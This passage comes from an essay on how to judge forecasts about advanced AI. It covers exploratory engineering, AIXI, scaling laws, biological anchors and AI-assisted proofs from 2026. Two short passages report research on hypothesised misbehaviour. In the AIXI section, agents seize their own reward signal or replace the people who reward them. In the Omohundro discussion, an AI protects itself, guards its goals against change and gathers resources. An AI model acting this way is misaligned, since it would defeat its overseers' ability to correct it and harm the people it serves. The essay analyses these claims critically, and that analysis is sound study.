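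The early forecasts that proved too optimistic and the recent ones that proved too pessimistic were mostly about different things. Simon and Minsky were predicting a whole mind, while most of the recent surprises concern tests and particular feats. The same person could be too pessimistic about when AI will pass an exam and too optimistic about when it will be able to do any job. People also tend to write forecasting questions about things that AI already seems to be improving at, so the questions are not a random sample of possible achievements. The recent record is a good reason to distrust a claim that today's methods cannot do some well-defined task within a few years, but it is weaker evidence about when a machine will surpass people at everything.

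### How much repeated failure counts against the possibility claim

Most of the failures described above were of timing or approach. They are still weak evidence against the possibility claim, and stronger evidence if the attempts had a good chance of success.

Suppose that someone begins 90% confident that such a mind is possible. If it is, each of five approaches has an independent 10% chance of producing one. All five then fail. If such a mind is possible, the chance of five failures is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and if it is impossible, the chance is 1. The new probability that it is possible is

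(0.90 × 0.59) / (0.90 × 0.59 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.84.

Five failures have lowered the person's confidence by only six percentage points, because five long shots would probably all have failed anyway. More attempts, or better ones, would change that confidence more.

| What failed | Probability that such a mind is possible |
|---|---|
| Five independent approaches with a 10% chance each | 0.84 |
| Twenty independent approaches with a 10% chance each | 0.52 |
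| Five independent approaches with a 30% chance each | 0.60 |
| Five independent approaches with a 50% chance each | 0.22 |
| Five versions of one approach, which had a 10% chance and would succeed or fail together | 0.89 |

Many AI projects of the 1960s and 1970s assumed that people could write down the rules of thought. If they failed because of that assumption, ten such failures are not much more evidence than one. A critic who wants to count them separately has to show that they failed for different reasons.

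Different approaches that all fail for the same reason can be strong evidence that the goal is impossible, if the reason would apply to any mind. Suppose that if the goal were impossible, all five approaches would certainly fail at the same obstacle, whereas otherwise five failures would share an obstacle only one time in ten. Finding a shared obstacle would then lower the probability that the goal is possible from 0.84 to about 0.35. Critics could also study the obstacle itself, which would give them a better argument than a list of failures.

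Dreyfus came closest to finding an obstacle that would stop any digital machine. Difficulties with context and ambiguity troubled one AI project after another for decades, so it was reasonable to suspect that no such machine could overcome them. Trained networks have since largely done so. Anyone who lost confidence in AI because of these difficulties should now regain some of it, though not necessarily all, since a machine that understands a sentence in context may still be unable to run a business for a year.

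## How to judge a claim about a machine not yet built

The record of past forecasts is only a rough guide to a new claim, and nobody can test a machine that does not exist. But people have sometimes reached correct conclusions about machines decades before anyone could build them, by calculating from known physics or mathematics and being careful about how much they concluded.

### Exploratory engineering

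Drexler calls this method exploratory engineering. He used it in the 1980s and 1990s to argue that machines could one day build objects atom by atom. In *The Once & Future Nano King*, the historian McCray (2013) describes the method as designing things that obey the laws of physics and chemistry but that nobody can build yet. An ordinary engineer's design leads to a product, but Nesov explains in *Exploratory Engineering* that an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce.

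Spaceflight is the standard example. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), recalls that engineers in the early 20th century understood rocket propulsion well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They did not yet have the skills to build them, but they were confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

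The main calculation is short. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁).

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket has to weigh 23 times as much with fuel as without it. Tanks, engines and payload together can then make up only 4.4% of the launch weight, so the rocket can't reach orbit if the tanks and engines alone take 10%.

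A rocket with two stages drops its first set of tanks halfway. Each stage then needs to supply only 4.7 kilometres a second, which requires 79% of its starting weight to be fuel. If tanks and engines take another 10%, about 11% is left for whatever the stage carries. The lower stage carries the upper stage, which carries the payload, so the payload is 11% of 11%, or about 1.2% of the launch weight.

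| Tanks and engines, as a share of each stage's starting weight | Payload with one stage | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cannot reach orbit | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 15% | Cannot reach orbit | 0.35% | 0.82% |
| 20% | Cannot reach orbit | 0.008% | 0.35% |

The bottom row shows the safety margin the method needs. An engineer unsure how light future metalworkers could make a tank could assume one twice as heavy as expected, and three stages would still reach orbit. Real rockets might do much better, so the calculation gives a lower limit on what is possible. A design that fails on paper proves much less. The one-stage rocket in the table cannot reach orbit, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no rocket could.

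*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) adds the example of Alan Turing. In the 1930s Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other if someone put the other's table on its tape. John von Neumann, Konrad Zuse and others worked out how to build computers several years later. Turing needed no safety margin because he had a mathematical proof. He could also prove limits that still apply to today's computers, such as that no machine of this kind can work out, for every program, whether the program will ever stop.

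These examples are all successes chosen after the fact. Drexler's main proposal is still unsettled. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) aimed at a more conservative standard of proof than his earlier popular work and considered a narrower range of machines. Even so, Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether anyone could build factories that place every atom precisely. Well-informed people can therefore still disagree after a careful calculation from known physics, at least until someone builds the machine.

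### Why the method gives no dates

A calculation can show that a machine would work without showing when it will be built. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation. Charles Babbage's 19th-century mechanical computer was workable in theory, but he never got it to work because machinists could not make the parts precisely enough. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* gives Babbage's computer as an example and says that the behavior of a molecular machine can be calculated, but timetables "can only be guessed at" because they depend on what people choose to fund and which tools other fields happen to supply.

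The economist Robin Hanson accused Drexler of confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that physical law allows Drexler's factories but found no argument for expecting them suddenly. He guessed that engineers had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years. At a steady pace, that would leave 63 to 243 years to go (Hanson said one to three centuries). Drexler's calculations are equally consistent with that pace and a much faster one. Drexler himself has written that revolutionary results "will not come quickly".

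Exploratory engineering is therefore a method for supporting possibility claims. It can also support an approach claim in outline, as it did for multistage chemical rockets, though engineers still had to learn how to make the parts.

### AIXI, and why minds are harder than rockets

Muehlhauser and Hibbard apply the method to AI, though they admit this stretches Drexler's definition. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. A chess computer with enough computing power could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. AIXI applies the same exhaustive approach to the whole world. It considers every computable way the world might be and weights each by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does. It revises the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations and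 always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

For example, suppose only two worlds are possible, one with a 10-bit program and one with a 12-bit program. The simpler world gets four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2. A red button gives a reward only in the simpler world and a blue button only in the more complex one, so the agent would press red. The agent then sees something that had a 10% chance in the simpler world and a 90% chance in the more complex one. The weights become 0.08 and 0.18, or 0.31 and 0.69 when rescaled to sum to 1, so the agent presses blue.

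AIXI is a precise description of a superior mind, and no agent could score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. But no computer can run it, because no general algorithm can compute a string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering and use versions that need only a finite amount of computation.

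A design can require a finite amount of computation that is still far too much to run in practice. An agent that has ten possible actions at each step and looks 100 steps ahead has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to compare. At 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer, that would take at least 2 × 10⁴⁹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A design that needs more computation than is physically available does not show that the machine could be built. Researchers have built an approximation of AIXI that plays Pac-Man, but some experts doubt that this approach leads to human-level AI.

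AIXI has been more useful for working out how certain agents would behave. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of reward-seeking agents would take control of their own reward signal, a form of wireheading. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace those people with something more reliable. Hibbard then found conditions under which an agent would avoid wireheading. One is that its goals refer to its model of the world instead of a reward signal. These conclusions hold whether or not anyone can build such agents, because they are only about what would follow if someone did.

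The method is weaker for minds than for rockets because nobody has an equation that gives a mind's ability to do research from its design. For rockets, Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the figure engineers need, the final speed, from the exhaust speed and the masses. Exploratory engineers can calculate how fast signals travel in a machine, how much it can store and how quickly its owner can copy it, but not how well it would think. They also can't easily tell how much margin to leave. Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain in full detail differ by a factor of ten million, and no amount of spare computing power is sure to make up for a missing idea about how thinking works.

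Minds are in one way easier to judge in advance than spacecraft were. Tsiolkovsky had never seen a spacecraft, but we already have a working example of a mind in the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. The calculation therefore only has to cover the step beyond the human level. If a computer could run a simulated brain, we can conclude that a faster computer could run it faster, even without a theory of thinking.

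### Turning a prediction into something testable

Most claims about future AI don't come with a calculation. Armstrong and colleagues put together tools for judging them. The first step is to identify the type of prediction, since different types fail in different ways.

| Type | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A machine will pass Turing's test of conversation by 2000 | The date passes |
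| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | The condition comes true but people keep their jobs |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a brain and simulating it | Someone carries out the plan and it fails |
| General statement | Nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge | Someone builds it without one |

They also ask how the forecaster reached the prediction. Some forecasters use a causal model, which predicts from known causes, or a non-causal model, which extends a trend without explaining it. Others take the outside view, make a philosophical argument or rely on their own judgement, with or without expertise.

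Many predictions combine these methods in a way that hides the weakest part. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers are 1,000 times faster, and estimates the date using Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. If speed doubles every two years, that takes about twenty years. The trend may be very reliable, but the figure of 1,000 is only the expert's opinion. If the true figure is a million, the wait is about forty years.

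The next step is to extract a statement that could turn out to be false, which is possible even for arguments that seem to predict nothing. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same instructions wouldn't understand it either. Searle put no limit on what such a computer could do, so nothing it did could refute him.

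Armstrong and colleagues found testable predictions in the intuitions behind the argument. If a machine made of brain-like parts can understand and a programmed computer only imitates understanding, a team using brain-like parts should be more likely to build a machine that converses like a person. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction. It looks wrong now, since the models that converse fluently run on ordinary chips, although their design borrows loosely from neurons. Another prediction was that programs made of labelled symbols would fail because the labels only seemed to carry meaning, and those programs did fail.

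Searle might well reject these predictions, as Armstrong and colleagues accept. They warn against choosing a version that is convenient for one side, and aim to find the most reasonable version and test it.

The next step is to look for hidden assumptions, including ones the forecaster never noticed. Lucas's argument from Gödel, for example, rests on the hidden assumption that a real program instantly knows everything its rules imply. Two people arguing about whether machines can think can then argue about that much narrower question instead. Each assumption uncovered makes the prediction weaker, because it no longer covers futures in which the assumption fails, but also more likely to be true.

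Readers also tend to let their opinion of a forecaster affect how they judge the forecast. When they cannot avoid knowing who made it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett. If the argument then seems better or worse, the forecaster's name was influencing them.

### Would the model survive a different history?

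People can examine a causal model's assumptions one at a time. A trend is harder to test because people may not know why it holds. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared.

One way to test a forecast is to ask whether the same method would have given a different answer if history had gone differently. Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions. He uses their timing to predict when the next one will come and how fast it will be, and he argues that it will involve AI. But the timing could easily have been different. A harsher climate could have delayed farming, the ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, and Europe might have had little coal. In any of these cases, the same method would have given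 another date for AI. Either the dates depended much less on accidents than historians think, or the pattern is a weak basis for a forecast.

Moore's law does better on this test. It is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially, as long as technological civilisation continued. The trend has survived several changes of technology. It may depend on a free market, though, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

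This test is useful, but it depends on the imagination and historical judgement of the person applying it. Passing it is a reason to take a trend seriously, but because the test concerns the past, it doesn't justify extending the trend indefinitely. A trend that was almost certain to appear could still be about to end, for instance because transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom.

### When an expert's judgement is worth having

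However carefully someone analyses a prediction, part of it usually depends on an expert's judgement. Research on experts in many fields suggests that their performance depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which includes these features:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
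| The subject stays the same | The subject keeps changing |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They soon learn whether they were right | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |

Feedback is especially important. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day for forty years has about 14,600 chances to learn from mistakes. An AI researcher who makes forecasts twenty years ahead sees the first result near the middle of a career and perhaps one more before retiring. Forecasts of when AI will arrive have nearly all the features in the right-hand column. According to Armstrong and colleagues, their one clear advantage is that everyone expects some of them to be wrong.

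The same researcher may be an excellent judge of whether a change to the training procedure will help, because someone who trains models every week gets quick feedback on that question. This skill need not carry over to predicting when machines will surpass people at everything. An expert can improve a long-range forecast by dividing it into parts, some of which do provide feedback. Experts are also often better at designing a simple model than at making the prediction themselves, so it can help to ask them for a model and use it to make the prediction. Kurzweil's trend lines, for example, proved more reliable than his opinion of his own success.

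When experts disagree, Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for objective signs, such as a good track record and a willingness to make clear predictions that could fail. They found no evidence that people are good at choosing between experts by personal impression.

### "Could" and "would"

People arguing about future machines often treat what a machine could do as what it would do. The clearest case that Armstrong and colleagues examine is a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that AIs of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed. He imagined a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to play good chess. To play better, it would improve and protect itself, guard its goal against changes and gather resources.

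Omohundro's argument shows that this could happen, because each step helps the machine win at chess and so is consistent with its programming. He needs a further argument to show that it would happen in nearly every AI.

One step in his argument is that an AI would come to act on a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and would always choose the action with the highest expected number. Agents that don't behave like this can lose out in predictable ways. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar for each swap it likes. After three swaps, a trader can leave it with the fruit it started with and three dollars less.

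Armstrong and colleagues reply that people have inconsistent preferences too, yet rarely lose money repeatedly to traders who exploit them. An AI that was equally good at avoiding such traders would have little reason to make its preferences consistent. Doing so could also be dangerous, because an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out. An AI that did not fully understand its own values might leave out something it cares about. Many people also turn down chances to gain power or improve their reasoning, so intelligent beings do not always have these drives.

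Armstrong and colleagues find four hidden assumptions in the stronger claim:

1. AIs would have different motives from the many people who lack these drives, or those people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
2. The benefits to an AI of becoming harder to exploit would outweigh the risks of changing itself.
3. Realistic AIs would be similar enough for one description to fit nearly all of them.
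4. The drives would be strong enough to override everything else.

If a claim depends on four assumptions, and each has an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. The real figure could be higher, since one assumption being true may well make the others more likely.

The weaker claim still matters. An engineer who learns that a bridge could collapse in a high wind doesn't wait for proof that it would. Armstrong and colleagues also think Omohundro's agent is useful as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves, because a designer can explain how a particular AI would differ from it.

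The lists of advantages by Yudkowsky and Sotala need the same care, because they mostly describe what digital minds could have. A mind that could copy itself might never have enough hardware to run a million copies, and one that could edit its own biases might make itself worse.

### Effort, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues also separate goals that people can reach with hard work and resources, which they call "grind", from goals that require a new idea. Progress through grind is fairly predictable. Moore's law is an extreme example, because the work of many engineers adds up to a steady trend. Insight is much harder to predict. They wrote that if building AI is as difficult as proving the Riemann hypothesis, forecasts of its date need much larger error bars.

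Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, which is close to a smooth function called li(x). The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π for every x from 2,657 upwards,

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. For a million, the limit is about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the formula gives about 78,628, so the real error is only 130. Computers had checked many such cases, but no amount of checking could cover every x.

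In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a known lower bound in a closely related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. The proof came three months later. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

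Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted his own account with the proof on 20 November. Stepanov had already proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. His proof depends on multiplicity, meaning how many times over an expression equals zero at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers, since finding one would be something like differentiating a number. Alpöge writes that he had the plan to combine two very different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right place to try it. Those ideas led him and Claude to examine a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, which is 1,000 when X is a million.

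Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, 45 days before the announcement. He says that once he had one particular argument, it was clear to him that the problem would fall given "enough all-nighters", so the proof took an insight and then a great deal of effort. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a team at Anthropic working with Claude replaced the original 17 million lines of code five days later with a version of about 76,000. Rubinstein checked both versions with independent programs and explained why the theorems in the code really do state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation.

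Hardly anyone foresaw when these events would happen, which supports Armstrong and colleagues on one point. But the need for an insight doesn't imply that a result is a long way off or that a machine can't achieve it, though people often take it that way. If nobody can predict when an idea will come, it may come much sooner than expected.

More effort can also bring an insight sooner by allowing more attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of finding the idea and people make n independent attempts a year, the average wait is 1/(np) years. If p is one in 10,000, the average wait is a century at 100 attempts a year and one year at 10,000. But nobody knows p beforehand. If it could be anything from one in a thousand to one in a million, the average wait at 10,000 attempts a year could be anything from five weeks to a century. AI can therefore make insights come sooner without making their timing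 easy to forecast.

More attempts help only if someone can recognise the right one. Lean can check a proof of any length, so mathematicians can let a model try many strange ideas. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything people can test conclusively. Someone looking for a better theory of how minds work has no such checker, and might collect a thousand ideas without knowing which is right.

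How much of the insight was Claude's is also debatable. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. Alpöge's account supports this for the choice of direction, but he also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is good evidence that a model can supply a crucial idea once an expert has guided it to the right approach, but weaker evidence that a model would have found that approach by itself.

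For forecasts of AI, it still matters whether effort is enough to build a superior mind. Armstrong and colleagues thought that simulating a whole brain was one of the few plans that anyone had convincingly argued would need only effort.

### Copying, from start to finish

We can apply all of these tools to one claimed advantage, the ease of copying a digital mind. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1994 article by Hanson, which predicts that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. This prediction is a scenario because it is conditional, and Hanson reached it largely through a causal model in which employers replace workers when copies cost less.

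Exploratory engineering is enough to show that an AI could be copied far faster than a person can be trained, because the calculation uses only known physics and leaves a wide margin for error. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up two trillion bytes, which a connection carrying ten billion bits a second can send in about 27 minutes. Even if the transfer took a hundred times longer, it would finish in less than two days, compared with two decades or more to raise and train a person.

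A prediction of "mass unemployment" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the share of working-age people with jobs will fall by at least ten percentage points within five years of the first system that can do most office jobs for a tenth of the usual wage. Someone who disagrees can propose different numbers, but the prediction needs some.

The largest hidden assumption is that there will be enough hardware to run the copies. Suppose each copy needs one advanced chip, ten million chips are available, and the world has 3.5 billion workers. Copies can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they would do the work of 42 million people, or 1.2% of the workforce. Employers would bid up the price of chips until a copy cost nearly as much as the worker it replaced. The prediction also assumes that demand for the work stays about the same. If copies did half of every lawyer's work and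 clients responded by buying twice as much legal advice, no lawyer would lose a job.

One way to test a claim about a future machine is to ask whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Software would be easy to copy in any world with digital computers, so that part of the claim is secure. The predicted effect on jobs is not secure, because it depends on the supply of chips when the first such system appears. The system would spread slowly if chips were scarce, but it could spread within months if they had been overproduced for years.

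Different parts of the claim call for different experts. Computer engineers get feedback on copying and running software every day, so their judgement about it is excellent. Economists have studied earlier machines that replaced workers, but they have never seen one that could do most office jobs, and feedback on their forecasts takes years. An engineer's confidence about copying software is therefore no reason to trust that engineer's forecasts about jobs.

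Some of the evidence comes from AI copies that already exist. Anthropic reports that when its team of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the other statements, checked one another's and proved them. This supports the claim that copies could do a wider range of work, but they would do it only if they were reliable at jobs no program can check, there were enough chips, and employers were free to replace their staff.

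Building the first suitable system may take an insight, but copying it takes only effort, and anyone who knows how fast factories produce chips can estimate how quickly the number of copies could grow. The five years in the test begin only when that first system appears, so a forecaster could be right about everything that follows and still have no idea which year the system will appear.

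## How to judge whether a given approach will succeed, and when

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Anyone who forecasts when machines will surpass people has to judge whether this approach can produce such machines and how long that will take.

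### Whether training on human text sets a ceiling

Chalmers excluded methods that only copy people from his argument that machines would pass the human level, and pretraining looks like one of those methods. A network gets the best possible score when its predictions match what people write, so a perfect network would write as people do, including their mistakes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton similarly argue that imitation can make a system competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman at important ones, because human data do not contain the theorems and other discoveries that people have yet to make.

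In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a writer picks the prime numbers 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A network that is given only "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. Similarly, a chemist copies a result from an instrument, but the network has to work it out from the description of the experiment. Predicting such texts perfectly would therefore require abilities their writers didn't have.

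*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse than a small version of GPT-3 at predicting the next token of a text. So human performance is not a natural limit on the training score. But a network may never learn to factor numbers, since factoring helps predict very few lines of text. And a network that could write a brilliant essay will still continue a mediocre one in a mediocre way, because that is the best prediction.

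A network can also do better than its teachers by cancelling out their errors. Suppose that in some chess position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A network that copies them exactly also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move plays the best move every time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method with a network trained on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500.

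The same method failed when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, perhaps because those games were less varied. Averaging also can't remove an error that most of the teachers share, so a network trained on the medical books of 1700 would recommend bloodletting.

Reinforcement learning can get past shared errors because it rewards any correct result. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Language models start from what pretraining taught them, and training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce about ten solutions to reinforce in 10,000 attempts.

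Silver and Sutton would agree, since they recommend learning from results. The ceiling argument is a good one against systems that only imitate humans, but developers no longer build their best models that way. How far a model can surpass its human starting point then depends largely on whether anyone can check its results.

### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

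Six months later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table of 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

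These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

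No human had written these proofs, so no model could have copied them from human text. They show that a system that starts from human writing can go beyond what people know. They don't show how much better prediction, averaging and reinforcement learning each contributed, and the count leaves out failed attempts. People also helped with some of the results, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis.

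The larger uncertainty is about work that nobody can check so conclusively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement METR gave recent models. In one, the models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, work can pass a check without being good. METR's list of research *Notes* includes a finding from March 2026 that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

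There is no longer serious doubt that trained networks can produce research mathematics beyond what people had achieved. The wider claim that they can surpass people at most kinds of thinking depends on whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work or developers find good ways to score that work.

### Comparing computers with the brain

The oldest way to predict when AI will match the human mind is to estimate the brain's computing power and work out when computers will reach it. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement. He knew from programming robots that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the same. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he multiplied the two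 figures to get 7.5 × 10¹³ instructions a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁴. He expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s.

He was nearly right about the hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $1,600 in 2022 does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. But the hardware alone does not think like a person, and the method does not estimate how long it will take to find the right software.

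The brain figure is also very uncertain, since estimates for simulating a brain in full detail go up to 10²⁵ operations a second. If computers double in speed every two years, they become ten times faster every 6.6 years, so going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁵ would take about 73 years.

Ajeya Cotra improved the method in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. ("TAI" is transformative AI, or AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, since training takes far more than running it briefly. One comparison is with a human childhood and youth, in which a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ in total. Another is with evolution, in which all the nervous systems in our ancestry may have done about 10⁴¹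 operations.

Cotra gave weight to these and several intermediate estimates. She then forecast when some project could afford each amount of computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. The median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

The weights are mostly a matter of judgement, and they matter a great deal because the childhood and evolution estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the computation a project can afford grows tenfold every two years, projects would reach the evolution estimate 34 years after the childhood estimate. By 2023, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the childhood estimate, without getting a system that could do everything a person can. Yudkowsky objected that a brain's use of computation is weak evidence of how much a machine of a different design needs. I think he is right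 about the childhood estimate. The evolution estimate is more useful, as a rough upper limit on the computation a blind search for a mind would take.

### Scaling laws

A more recent tool measures the networks themselves by their loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading "I really like", the model gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 40%, the loss for this token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If it is 80%, the loss is about 0.22. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better.

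Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as they use more computation for training. A scaling law describes the pattern with a fitted formula:

L = aC^(−b) + L∞.

L is the loss and C is the computation. The constant a sets the size of the part of the loss that training can remove, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as computation grows. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With a = 1, b = 0.15 and L∞ = 1.7, each tenfold increase in computation removes 29% of the gap between L and L∞, and halving the gap takes about 100 times as much computation.

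The table compares those invented values with a second set, where a = 1.4, b = 0.096 and L∞ = 1.3.

| Computation (smallest run = 1) | Loss, if the floor is 1.7 | Loss, if the floor is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.83 | 1.67 |

The two formulas are hard to tell apart from the three smallest runs alone, but they imply very different results for the largest.

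Good scaling laws can still predict a model's loss accurately. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The physicist Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning contributes.

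Small experiments can also mislead forecasters when a method's benefits grow with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves only about 10% at a small scale but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A forecaster who tested it only on small runs would dismiss it.

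To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to predict how fast computation will grow, which depends on budgets, chip factories and power stations. The forecaster also has to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### From loss to abilities

Loss usually falls smoothly, but a model can go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding over a fairly small range. This can happen on long tasks, where uncorrected mistakes add up. The figures below are for a task with 50 steps.

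| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

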